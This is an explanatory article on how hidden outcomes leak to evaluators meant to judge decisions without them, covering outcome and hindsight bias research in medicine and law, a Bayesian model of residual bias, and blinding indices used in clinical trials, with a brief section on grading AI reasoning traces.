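# Outcome leakage: how hidden results reach evaluators who are meant to judge decisions and reasoning without them

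## Judging a decision with its result hidden, and how the result gets out

Outcome-blind evaluation means judging a decision, a study or a piece of reasoning without knowing how it turned out. A hospital may want it when reviewing a doctor's past decision, a journal when refereeing a manuscript, and an AI developer when grading a language model's reasoning. The aim is to avoid giving credit or blame for luck. It fails if the evaluator can work out the result anyway.

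Suppose a hospital asks a senior physician to rate a colleague's decision, made one afternoon, to keep a patient on an ordinary ward instead of moving him to intensive care. The patient died that night. Before the physician sees the record, a clerk removes the death certificate, the final summary and every line with the word "died", but leaves in a nurse's entry from 4:40 in the morning that reads "called daughter, on her way in". Nurses seldom call relatives at that hour unless a patient is doing badly, so the physician can probably guess that he died. The *review packet* is everything the physician is given to read. The *decision-time information* is what her colleague knew, or could have known, that afternoon. The nurse's entry is in the review packet but is not part of the decision-time information.

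### Why hide the result at all

The argument for hiding a decision's result from evaluators is that it arrives after the decision, so nobody could have used it to decide better. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, argue that an outcome by itself cannot improve a decision unless the decision-maker is clairvoyant. They gave the name *outcome bias* to the error of rating the same decision better or worse because of how it turned out.

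They also explain when a result is fair evidence. A judge who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a disaster as a sign that somebody ignored a warning. If all the judge knows about a space shuttle launch is that the shuttle was lost, a bad decision is a reasonable first guess. A judge can also learn the odds for next time from results, as when someone draws cards from a deck of unknown make-up. The result adds nothing about a particular decision only when the judge already knows everything the decision-maker knew, so the case for hiding results is strongest then. When the judge knows less, hiding the result removes some real evidence.

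*Hindsight bias* is closely related to outcome bias. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event ended overestimate how likely that ending looked beforehand. Both biases can affect the same judgment. A reviewer who learns of a death may come to think it was foreseeable, and may also rate the decision lower even when she has been given the odds. Baron and Hershey stated the odds in their experiments to isolate the outcome's direct effect on the rating.

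### What the experiments found

In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey gave 20 undergraduates 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to operate. The students rated the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, the gap was 0.70 points. Each student saw both versions of a case, spaced apart, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably shrank the effect.

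The students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the text told them, so another experiment used bets settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take a certain $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Forty participants rated him on a scale from −30 to 30. When he gambled, his average rating was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected his rating even when he took the $200. He got 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

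In the last experiment, each of the 111 students saw only one ending for each case. They imagined a partner choosing for both of them between an ordinary deck of cards and a "mystery" deck of unknown make-up, with $20 each if the card was red. In one version, the partner drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, because a black card is a hint that the mystery deck has few red cards. A partner who switched after losing the first draw therefore chose better than one who switched after winning it. Yet after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the partner decide again and one became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

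Believing that outcomes shouldn't count did little to prevent outcome bias. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants in their first experiment whether outcomes ought to count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

The original sample was only 20 people, but a larger study has replicated the finding. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) reran the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw a single ending, and preregistered their analysis. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.1 standard deviations. Unlike the 1988 students, these participants said on average that the outcome should count. Only 44 said it should not, and they showed the bias too. Telling raters to ignore the result may therefore mean asking many of them to drop a standard they hold, which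 is a reason to withhold the result instead.

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested 112 practising anaesthesiologists rather than students or online workers. The reviewers judged the care in 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Cheney told a safety meeting that the cases came from a file of closed malpractice claims and that each reviewer saw only one version of each, as Cooper reported in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28. This pattern appeared in 15 of the 21 pairs.

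Later studies in emergency medicine found some cases where the bias did not appear. Banham-Hall and Stevens (2019) asked 93 British doctors to score the care in three invented cases, each randomly assigned an ending in which the patient either recovered fully or died shortly after going home. For a patient with a swollen leg, the doctors scored identical care as good after a recovery and poor after a death. For a headache, they scored it as adequate after a recovery and poor after a death. For chest pain, the ending made no clear difference. Simon Carley reviewed the study in *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, a post on the emergency-medicine blog St Emlyn's. He pointed out that the study was small, came from a single centre and had an unclear method of recruitment, but thought the result was consistent with what was already known.

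The most informative designs include a group that isn't told the outcome, because only a comparison with that group shows whether good outcomes raise ratings or bad ones lower them. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) used this design with 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*. The table shows the share of these doctors who called the care adequate.

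| Case, with the quality the researchers intended | Bad ending | No ending given | Good ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma (below average) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In a fourth case, a headache patient who received excellent care, the outcome didn't affect the doctors' judgments. Hindsight bias followed the same pattern. Doctors who read that the abdominal-pain patient did badly estimated a 32% chance of a bad outcome, compared with 15% among doctors who read no ending. For the headache case, every group's estimate was between 6% and 8%.

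The bad outcome accounted for nearly all of the shift in doctors' judgments in the abdominal-pain case, and the good outcome for nearly all of it in the chest-pain case. Perhaps this is only because most doctors already accepted the care in the first case and rejected it in the second, which left approval room to move mainly in one direction. The Dutch team had borrowed its cases from Gupta and colleagues (2011). That paper, *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments of the quality of care*, found that good outcomes raised ratings more than bad ones lowered them. It used a 100-point scale rather than a yes-or-no question, so the two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Both support hiding good outcomes as well as bad ones.

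Gupta's team, which studied 587 emergency physicians, also found that the bias was largest for care of middling quality, where it shifted ratings by about one step on the scale, such as from "good" to "average". Ratings of clearly good or clearly bad care shifted less. This is a problem for case review, because a panel's opinion is most useful in the middling cases. The team did not find the bias concentrated in particular people, so a hospital could not remove it by dropping a few bad reviewers. Seniority made no difference in the British study, and years of experience made none in the Dutch one, though Aiyer and colleagues cite other work in which seniority weakened the effect.

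All of these experiments stated the outcome outright, but a leak usually reveals less. Zwaan and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, studied a situation somewhat closer to that of the physician with the nurse's note. They asked 37 physicians to list the cognitive biases in eight write-ups of a diagnosis, whose endings implied that the diagnosis was either right or wrong. The physicians listed an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They hardly agreed on which biases were present, which suggests that many of them were reading the faults into the text.

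In a British study, *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) observed some of that rereading as it happened. They gave groups of doctors a psychiatric case and revealed halfway through the discussion that it had ended in suicide, in homicide or without incident. The doctors kept to their management plans, but those who heard of a homicide went back to passages about risk to others that they had given less attention before. The study had only ten participants and its results are preliminary, so it illustrates the effect more than it measures it.

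### Three settings

Case review is the setting with the longest record of evidence. Doctors review the notes of a patient's care in regular hospital meetings on deaths and complications, in malpractice suits or in national programmes. The United Kingdom mandates such reviews, and *Mortality case note review use for hospital care quality improvement* (Te, 2021) reports moderate to high disagreement between clinicians who judge the same notes. A commentary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, recommends hiding the patient's outcome from anyone who classifies diagnostic mistakes, and notes that radiologists read chest X-rays differently when they know the outcome. The packet here is a medical record, which many people wrote to treat the patient, not for a blinded reader.

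In results-free review, a journal sends referees a manuscript without its results and discussion, so that they judge the question and the methods. The worry is the same as with the anaesthesiologists: a referee who sees a striking finding may think better of the design that produced it. The authors usually know their results by the time they write the paper, and they can let them slip in the parts that remain. (A registered report avoids this, because the journal accepts the plan before anyone has collected or analysed the data.)

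The newest setting is the grading of AI reasoning. Many language models write out their steps, called a *reasoning trace*, before they give a final answer. A grader, either a person or another language model acting as an *AI judge*, can be asked whether the steps are sound without being told whether the answer was right. A model can reach a right answer through bad steps, and a grader who knows the answer was right may accept those steps. The hidden result is whether the answer was right or, if the model was forecasting, what happened. The model's text may still hint at the result, for example through its tone or length.

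### What counts as a leak

*Outcome leakage* is information in the material shown to an evaluator that reveals the hidden result beyond what was knowable when the decision was made. If the patient on the ward was 91 and already in septic shock, a reviewer will expect a death, but that isn't leakage, because the doctor could have expected it that afternoon too. A good evaluator should use those facts, and removing them would spoil the review. The nurse's entry is different because it was written after the doctor decided.

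A leak doesn't have to reveal the result with certainty. The entry makes a death more likely but doesn't prove it, since the daughter might have been coming to sign a form. How much a clue of a given strength should change a reader's estimate can be calculated.

### How the result gets out

A result gets out most simply when whoever prepared the material misses an explicit mention of it. For example, a clerk might delete the final summary from a medical record but overlook a billing code for a post-mortem, or an editor might remove the results section from a manuscript but leave a sentence in the introduction that states the finding. A careful search can, in principle, catch most of these mentions.

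Indirect details are harder to find, since each looks harmless on its own. Examples are the call to the daughter and an odd sample size in a methods section, from which a referee might infer that the researchers stopped early because the effect was already clear. Searching for a list of words won't find such details, because readers infer the result from them by knowing how hospitals or laboratories work.

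A writer who already knows the result may, even in good faith, let it influence what they include and how much weight they give it. In *Mai i te Kaitirotiro Tūpāpaku* (2024), a notice prompted by a coroner's report, the Medical Council of New Zealand tells doctors not to amend a patient's notes after they learn of the death. Doctors must put corrections and second thoughts in a separate note. The rule exists to protect the record, but it would also help anyone preparing a blinded packet, because they could remove the separate note whole. If a doctor had quietly rewritten the original entry, there would be nothing obvious to remove. Knowledge of a result probably colours writing about some kinds of event more often than others. A University of Münster research project on Wikipedia, *Reception and production of scientific information in Wikipedia*, found hindsight bias in articles about disasters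 but not in articles about other kinds of event.

The selection of a case for review can reveal its result before the evaluator reads the record. Plaum and colleagues note that cases with poor outcomes are more likely to be investigated, even where the care was no worse. *The effect of peer review on mortality rates* (2016) describes a German hospital group in which outside physicians reviewed records once a hospital's death rate had risen above the expected level. A reviewer who knows of that trigger already knows something about the results. Britain's medical examiners, whose role St Emlyn's mentions, review every hospital death, so they always know that the patient died. Redacting the records doesn't solve this problem, and a hospital would have to mix in cases that ended well to keep the result hidden.

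Finally, the evaluator may already know the result. The physician may have heard about the death, a referee may have seen the findings at a conference, and an AI judge's training data may have included the event. In such cases the packet omits the result but contains enough detail (a date, a rare disease, a distinctive research question) for the evaluator to identify the case and recall the result. Removing those details can help, but many of them were known at the time of the decision and are needed to judge it fairly.

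### Hidden results and other hidden facts

People hide many things from evaluators besides results. In a clinical trial, the staff who assess patients often do not know the *treatment allocation*, meaning which patients received the drug and which the placebo. Journals may hide the authors' names from referees. The methods for checking whether the information stayed hidden are much the same in each case. The simplest is to ask the evaluators to guess it, and most published tests of that kind concern treatment allocation.

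Findings about blinding in clinical trials and peer review apply only partly to hidden results. Trial assessors see how the patient fared but must not know the treatment, whereas case reviewers must judge the treatment without knowing how the patient fared. The clues therefore differ. In a trial, side effects can reveal which treatment a patient received, and so can a visible recovery if the drug works. In peer review, a referee can infer a study's result from the author's name only through what they happen to know about that author. When trial staff guess allocations correctly more often than chance, this is evidence that blinding can fail in practice, but it can't be used to estimate how often medical records reveal deaths or methods sections reveal findings.

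## How a clue about the result turns into bias

How much the nurse's entry about the daughter distorts the review depends on how far it moves the physician's belief about the outcome, and on how strongly that belief affects her rating. A simple model joins the two:

*rating = quality + D × belief that the outcome was good*

Her belief runs from 0, when she is sure the patient died, to 1, when she is sure he lived. D is the number of points between her ratings of the same decision at those two extremes. D includes both hindsight bias and outcome bias.

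When evaluators know every outcome, decisions that ended well score D points more than equally good decisions that ended badly. When they don't, the gap becomes

*remaining bias = D × (average belief in a good outcome when the outcome was good − the same average when it was bad)*

If the packets contain no clue, the two averages are equal and the bias is zero. Evaluators may still be too pessimistic about outcomes in general, but this pessimism affects every case alike.

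### A worked example

Suppose D is 30 points on a 100-point scale and half of the cases ended badly. (A D of this size is plausible, since the approval rates of Caplan's anaesthesiologists moved by about 30 percentage points.) A clue, such as a night-time call to relatives, appears in 60% of the bad cases and 20% of the good ones. Among 100 bad and 100 good cases, 80 packets contain the clue, and 60 of them belong to bad cases, so a reader who finds the clue should be 75% sure of a bad outcome. Of the 120 packets without it, 40 belong to bad cases, so a reader who finds no clue should put the chance at 33%. Both figures follow from Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence.

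In the bad cases, this reader puts the chance of a bad outcome at 58% on average, because she puts it at 75% six times out of ten and at 33% otherwise. In the good cases, her average is 42%. The difference is one sixth, and one sixth of 30 points is 5 points.

Some readers conclude from the phone call that the patient died, when it only makes his death 75% likely, and they read the rest of the record believing that he died. If they see no call, they assume that he lived. Such a reader is certain of a bad outcome in 60% of the bad cases and 20% of the good ones, which leaves a bias of 12 points. Another reader might notice a call but not the absence of one, and so stay at 50% when there is none.

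| How the reader treats the clue | Belief in a bad outcome with the clue | Belief without it | Average in bad cases | Average in good cases | Bias left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates by Bayes' rule | 75% | 33% | 58% | 42% | 5 points |
| Makes a firm guess | 100% | 0% | 60% | 20% | 12 points |
| Overlooks its absence | 75% | 50% | 65% | 55% | 3 points |

If the first two readers guessed the outcomes, they would give identical answers and be right 70% of the time, yet one has more than twice the bias of the other. A blinding index, which summarises such guesses in one number, therefore can't show how large the bias is unless the readers also say how sure they are.

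### Whether a suspicion counts in proportion

The 5-point figure assumes that a reader who is 75% sure of a bad outcome takes off 75% of the points that a reader who is certain would, but real readers may not behave like this. Because the clue is 40 percentage points more common in bad cases, the bias in the example is always 40% of the difference between the rating a reader gives when 33% sure of a bad outcome and the rating she gives when 75% sure. If she marks a doctor down only when she is at least 90% sure, those ratings are the same and the clue causes no bias. If she takes off the full 30 points as soon as a bad outcome seems more likely than not, the bias is 12 points, the same as with firm guesses.

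The Dutch study by Plaum and colleagues allows a rough check. In its abdominal-pain case, 44% of doctors approved after reading a bad ending and 88% after reading a good one. Doctors who read no ending put the chance of a bad one at 15%. If approval falls in a straight line as that chance rises, about 81% of them should have approved, and 84% did. The good ending may have raised approval so little because the doctors already expected it. But this is only one case, and the percentage of doctors who answer yes isn't quite the same as a rating.

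A mock-jury experiment gives more direct evidence that belief alone can change a judgment. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) wrote a mock trial in which a city decides not to pay for a winter operator on its drawbridge, debris builds up under the bridge, the river floods and a bakery is damaged. Matt Groebe, a psychology student, adapted the case and described the results in The Jury Expert, a magazine about jury research. In one experiment, the trial transcript left out how bad the damage was. Some mock jurors first read about a flood that did little harm, then wrote down the most likely damage to the bakery. Others read about severe floods in Nashville and wrote down the worst damage. In the first group, 52% found the city liable, compared with 76% in the second. Both groups had the same information about the flood in the case. They knew it had happened but not how severe it was. However, reading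 about a disaster may have made people harsher for reasons other than their beliefs about the damage.

D also varies from case to case. Gupta's team found the largest outcome bias for care of middling quality, so a clue of a given strength probably biases evaluators most in those cases.

### Several clues at once

Weak clues can combine into a strong one. To account for a clue, the reader multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often the clue appears in bad cases than in good ones. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016), an essay on when courts should consider outcomes, gives the example of a juror who thinks the odds of guilt are 1 to 3, then hears testimony that is six times more likely if the defendant is guilty. The odds become 6 to 3, or a two-thirds chance of guilt.

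The phone call is three times as likely in bad cases, so it raises a reader's odds of a bad result from even to 3 to 1, or 75%. A second clue of the same strength, perhaps the lack of any follow-up appointment, raises them to 9 to 1, or 90%, and a third would bring the probability to 96%. If the second clue is as common as the first, it raises the bias of a reader who uses Bayes' rule from 5 points to nearly 9. A clerk who checks a packet line by line could reasonably pass each detail and still send out a packet that makes the result fairly obvious.

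The multiplication works only if the clues are independent, meaning that among patients with the same outcome, having one clue doesn't make the other more likely. A switchboard log entry for the same call to the daughter adds no information, so a reader who counts it as a second clue will be 90% sure when she should be 75% sure.

### What the choice of cases gives away

How much a reviewer can infer about a case's outcome from its selection depends on the hospital's review policy. Suppose 5% of a hospital's decisions end badly, and it reviews all of those and one in fifty of the rest. Out of 1,000 decisions, it reviews 50 that ended badly and 19 that ended well. A reviewer who knows these figures should put the chance of a bad outcome at 72% before reading the case.

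This lowers all her ratings equally. With D at 30 points, a reviewer who starts at 72% instead of 5% takes about 20 points off every decision. Cases that ended well lose as many points as those that ended badly, so comparing the two groups shows no bias. The loss appears only when her ratings are compared with those of people who don't know how the hospital chose its cases.

Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, analysed the judgments of 22 British specialists who read the records of 191 patients who had died and said whether each death was preventable. They answered "probably not" or "definitely not" 77% of the time, so knowing about the deaths didn't lead them to condemn most of the care. But because the set included no survivors to compare with, it can't show how much harsher that knowledge made them. The specialists also disagreed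 a great deal. Only 27% of the variation in their scores came from differences between the cases, and in a similar American set the figure was about 23%. These figures reflect disagreement between reviewers, so they would not reveal an error that all the reviewers shared.

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing cases for reasons other than their outcome. In *Design of a study on suboptimal cognitive acts in the diagnostic process*, Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues (2009) selected 248 patients because they came to hospital short of breath. A reviewer could infer from this that the patients were ill, but not that anything had gone wrong with their care.

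Jurors in a negligence suit are in much the same position as the hospital's reviewer. The law asks them to judge the defendant by what he knew before the injury, but, as Kamin and Rachlinski point out, they always do so after the harm has occurred. Wittlin argues that jurors may reasonably take the harm into account, since negligence is much more common among drivers who hit another car while changing lanes than among all drivers who change lanes. Others, including Judge Richard Posner, think jurors should start every civil case at even odds.

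A court can't hide the injury from jurors, but it can hide how severe it was by splitting the trial, so that they decide who is liable before they hear about the damage. Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, cites a 1963 report in which defendants won 56% of split trials and 34% of ordinary ones. The cases that judges chose to split may have differed from the rest, but in a simulated trial, too, plaintiffs won less often when the trial was split (62.5% of the time, compared with 87.5%). Peters thought splitting was worth trying, but Rachlinski (1998), in *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight*, concluded that it could reduce the bias only to a limited extent.

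Another of Groebe's experiments compared split trials with judgments made in advance. When mock jurors heard the whole story of the flood, 95% found the city liable. When they didn't hear how bad the damage was, 54% did. Of the people who judged before any flood, 41% thought the city should have to employ the bridge operator. The Jury Expert presents this as evidence that splitting essentially eliminates hindsight bias, because the difference between 54% and 41% was not statistically significant. That claim is too strong, because a real difference of 13 points can easily fail to reach significance, and the people judging in advance answered a different question.

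Sometimes the severity is hard to hide too. The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut doubted that splitting the trial would help much in a suit over a crash that killed a father and injured his two children. The jurors needed photographs of the destroyed vehicle to follow the testimony about liability, and they would know from the photographs that the crash was catastrophic.

### Good prediction is not leakage

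Good decisions lead to good results more often than bad ones do, so a reader can guess outcomes better than chance even from a packet with no leak. Suppose half of all decisions are sound, and 70% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones turn out well. A reader who can tell sound decisions from unsound ones will predict good outcomes for the sound ones and bad outcomes for the rest, and will be right 70% of the time. The readers who relied on the phone call got the same score. The number of right guesses therefore doesn't show whether a reader found a clue or is good at judging decisions.

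The right benchmark for detecting a leak is how well people can predict the result from decision-time information alone. Baron and Hershey don't propose this benchmark, but it fits their three categories of information: *actor information*, which only the decision-maker had; *judge information*, which only the evaluator has; and *joint information*, which both have. A leak is judge information that helps the evaluator work out the result. If people guess the result correctly 70% of the time from the decision-time information and 80% of the time from the whole packet, the extra 10 points suggest a leak. If both groups score 70%, the guesses provide no evidence of one.

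This benchmark takes more work than a comparison with 50%. Somebody has to decide what was knowable at the time, and the date of an entry doesn't always show this. A nurse may write at midnight about something she and the doctor both saw at noon. The doctor may also have noticed things at the bedside that nobody wrote down, so the written record would make the result look less predictable than it was. The two groups of readers must also be equally good at predicting, or a difference in skill will look like a leak.

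A packet can also meet the benchmark but get an unfair rating. A reader who expects the 91-year-old in septic shock to die may rate the doctor lower because of that expectation. The model applies to this expectation too, even though the expectation comes from facts that belong in the packet.

### When a clue is fair evidence

If unsound decisions fail more often, a sign of failure is some evidence of an unsound decision, which is a reason not to remove it. Wittlin makes this argument about courts, using the case of *Sherrod v. Berry*. A police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat, and a search of the body found no weapon. Most of the appeal judges thought the absence of a weapon was irrelevant, because the officer couldn't have known about it when he fired. The dissenting judges thought it could help jurors judge how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer's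 description. The dissenters seem right on this point, since the jurors hadn't seen the movement themselves.

According to Sanchirico's *Finding Error* (2003), it is reasonable to use an outcome to judge what someone else knew when that person may have been in a position to know the odds and may now be unable or unwilling to say everything they knew. Both conditions can hold in a hospital review, where the doctor under review may have written much of the record.

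Even then, a clue is usually weaker evidence about the decision than about the outcome. With the same figures as before, a reader who knows only that a decision turned out badly should raise the chance that it was unsound from 50% to 70%. A reader who knows only about the phone call is 75% sure of a bad outcome, but she should raise the chance of an unsound decision only to 60%, because the call is evidence about the decision only insofar as it is evidence about the outcome. Clues to a good outcome may be even weaker evidence about the decision. Zwaan's team states, as background rather than as a finding, that most cognitive errors do not lead to harm. If so, a patient's recovery is weak evidence of whether the doctor reasoned well.

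The clue's value also falls as the reader learns more about what the decision-maker knew. Wittlin gives the example of a father who bets half his children's money on black at roulette. Everyone knows the odds, so whether he wins has no bearing on whether the bet was prudent. Most real decisions are less clear-cut, and some outcomes are strong evidence. A sponge left in a patient's abdomen is much stronger evidence of negligence than a fatal heart attack after surgery, although the heart attack is the worse result. But the reviewer most needs to know whether the surgical team counted its sponges before closing, and the packet can include that without the outcome.

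People also tend to read too much into outcomes. In the original flood experiment, everyone received the same background facts. Sanchirico reports that fewer than a quarter of those judging in advance put the chance of a flood above 10%, compared with well over half of those who knew one had happened. However, he warns that some experiments overstate the bias because they leave room for reasonable inference about what the decision-maker knew. Likewise, if researchers measure the model's D with thin case descriptions, part of D will be reasonable inference, and the bias they calculate from it will be too large.

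## Testing whether blinding held by asking evaluators to guess

In a guess test, evaluators guess the hidden fact, and a researcher compares their guesses with the truth. In clinical trials, patients, therapists or the assessors who score patients' condition guess who received which treatment. Researchers can adapt the test to a hidden outcome.

### How to run the test

Researchers who ask very early may miss a leak that hasn't reached people yet, but if they ask late, some patients may have visibly recovered, and people may guess the treatment from that. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, recommend asking before the treatment has had time to work but long enough after it for a leak to have happened. Van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Blinding of outcome assessors and its association with outcome*, suggest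 asking assessors twice, before and after they assess the patient. The change between the two answers shows how much the assessment revealed. Asking can also make people suspicious. Webster, Bishop and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials*, acknowledge this risk but cite evidence that asking six times during a trial gave much the same result as asking twice.

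The usual question offers the two treatments as answers, and many researchers add "don't know". That option is fair to people who have no idea, but others choose it for different reasons. In a heart trial that Petroff's team helped to run, patients had either a real or a sham procedure and said straight afterwards which they thought it was. At one hospital, 8 of 28 patients answered "don't know", compared with 52 of 72 at another. The team thinks the difference came from how staff and patients talked to each other, and recommends leaving the option out so that people with no idea pick an answer at random. However, some people will leave the question blank rather than guess.

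One compromise is to let people answer "don't know", then ask those who do for their best guess. Arroyo-Fernández, Avendaño-Coy and colleagues (2021) did this in *A New Approach to Assess Blinding for Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Treatment*, asking 77 fibromyalgia patients whether they had received a real or a simulated current through the scalp. Of the 45 who first said "don't know", 19 then guessed correctly, which is no better than chance. In a 1994 trial of statins, 124 of the 246 people who guessed at the second step were right. "Don't know" seems to have been a sincere answer in both trials, which the researchers could not have learned without the second question.

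Evaluators should also say how sure they are of their guesses. Van der Ende's team analysed guesses from IMS III, a stroke trial that compared a clot-dissolving drug alone with the drug plus a procedure inside the blocked artery. Ninety days after the stroke, assessors who had not treated the patient scored the patient's disability and then guessed the treatment. They were right for 58% of the 459 patients. They were right in 86% of the 28 cases where they felt very sure, 67% of the 105 where they felt somewhat sure, and 53% of the other 326. So the allocation seems to have been obvious in a few cases and well hidden in most, which the overall figure doesn't show.

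Finally, the researcher should ask people why they guessed as they did, because a bitter taste, a side effect and a patient's chance remark need different fixes. The researcher should treat the answers with some scepticism. When Petroff's team asked patients whether they had relied on definite information or just an assumption, some of the "information" turned out to be a guess or an unlikely reading of some signal.

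### Turning the guesses into a number

The percentage of correct guesses is easy to understand, but it depends on group sizes and on how the researcher treats "don't know" answers. Researchers therefore often report a blinding index instead. The formulas below follow Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*.

James's index, from 1996, gives one number for the whole trial:

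*J = ½ × [1 + P_D + (1 − P_D) × (P_O − P_E) / P_E]*

P_D is the share of all answers that are "don't know". P_O is the share of the remaining answers that are wrong, and P_E is the share expected to be wrong if the guesses had nothing to do with the truth. Among the people who guessed, P_E is the share who said "active" times the share who were on placebo, plus the share who said "placebo" times the share who were on the active treatment. (James also gives each wrong guess a weight of 0.5, but with these three answers the weight cancels out.) J is 0 if everyone guesses correctly, about 0.5 if everyone guesses at random, and 1 if everyone says "don't know".

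Bang's index, from 2004, gives a separate number for each group:

*B = (R − W) / N*

R is the number of people in the group who guess correctly, W is the number who guess wrongly, and N is the number who answer, including those who say "don't know". B is 1 if everyone is right, −1 if everyone is wrong, and 0 if right and wrong guesses are equal in number.

The index that Petroff and colleagues proposed in 2024 is a subtraction:

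*S = p_A − p_B*

Here p_A and p_B are the shares of people in the active and placebo groups who guess "active". If both are 90%, S is 0, because a person's guess doesn't help predict which group they are in.

The average of Bang's two indices equals S. When nobody says "don't know", Bang's index is p_A − (1 − p_A), or 2p_A − 1, in the active group and (1 − p_B) − p_B, or 1 − 2p_B, in the placebo group. Their average is p_A − p_B, which is S. If some people do say "don't know", the average equals S after counting half of those answers as "active" guesses and half as "placebo" guesses, as Petroff's team recommends.

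If the groups are the same size, the percentage of correct guesses is 50% plus half the average, counting each "don't know" as half right. An average of 0.40 therefore means that 70% of guesses are right. A negative average means that people tend to guess the wrong group, so they can still tell the groups apart but have the labels reversed.

The next table compares the indices. The first four rows are invented cases from Petroff and colleagues, each with 100 people per group. The last row is a real acupuncture trial that used a sham treatment as the placebo. Each triplet gives the number of people who answered "active", "placebo" and "don't know".

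| What happened | Active group | Placebo group | James | Bang, active and placebo | Average of Bang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tosses a coin | 50, 50, 0 | 50, 50, 0 | 0.50 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Half know, half have no idea | 50, 0, 50 | 0, 50, 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A few know | 15, 0, 85 | 0, 15, 85 | 0.85 | 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Everyone is wrong | 0, 100, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 1 | −1 and −1 | −1 |
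| Nearly everyone says "active" | 42, 0, 0 | 19, 2, 0 | 0.44 | 1 and −0.81 | 0.10 |

James's index is the same in the first two rows, although nobody knows their treatment in one and half of the people do in the other. In the third row, Muñoz Laguna and colleagues leave out the "don't know" answers when they calculate S and get 1, the worst possible score, whereas Petroff's team gets 0.15. Both values are reasonable, because everyone who guessed was right but only 15% of people guessed. S is therefore hard to interpret when a report doesn't also give the number of "don't know" answers.

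### A trial with two kinds of guessers

In *Effect of percutaneous electrical stimulation with high-frequency alternating currents at 30 kHz*, Martín-Caro Álvarez, Serrano-Muñoz and colleagues (2023) passed a current through needles placed beside a forearm nerve. Half of their 48 healthy volunteers received it for 20 minutes. For the others, the researchers raised the current until the volunteer felt a tingle, then lowered it to zero. Afterwards, the volunteers and the assessor guessed which treatment had been given, choosing from five answers that separated strong beliefs from weaker ones and included "don't know".

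| Who guessed | Bang, active group | Bang, sham group | Average of Bang | James |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 0.46 | −0.44 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Assessor | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

Volunteers in both groups leaned towards "active" to about the same degree, so their guesses revealed almost nothing about who had received the current. The assessor's guesses revealed a lot. If everyone had made a firm guess, the averages would mean that about 50% of the volunteers' guesses and 73% of the assessor's were right. (The five-answer version of the index gives weaker beliefs less weight, so these percentages are approximate.)

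This difference doesn't show in the active group alone, where the volunteers scored 0.46 and the assessor 0.48. Martín-Caro Álvarez and colleagues labelled both "unblinded" in that group. The 0.46 is the surplus of right guesses over wrong ones, so if every guess was firm, 73% of the volunteers guessed correctly. The paper misreads it as 46% guessing correctly, which would be slightly worse than chance.

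The volunteers' result is a little surprising, because 46% of the active group reported numbness and only 8% of the sham group did. Perhaps the brief tingle was enough to convince people they were getting the real treatment. The trial doesn't show how the assessor could tell. The assessor measured how much pressure the volunteers could take before it hurt, and this rose in the active group compared with the sham group, so the treatment's effect may have been the clue.

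### Where the usual cut-offs mislead

Researchers commonly call blinding successful if James's index is above 0.5, or if Bang's is between −0.2 and 0.2 in each group. Some use ±0.3 for Bang's index instead. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues call these cut-offs ad hoc and prefer that researchers report the estimates with their confidence intervals.

The acupuncture trial in the earlier table fails on both rules, although its guesses revealed little. Some researchers deal with this by treating it as a special case, called "wishful thinking", when people in both groups tend to think they got the real treatment. In Bang's *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios* (2016), simulated trials had the least bias when people guessed at random or showed this pattern. That fits the model in which bias depends on the difference in belief between groups, not on how optimistic everyone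 is.

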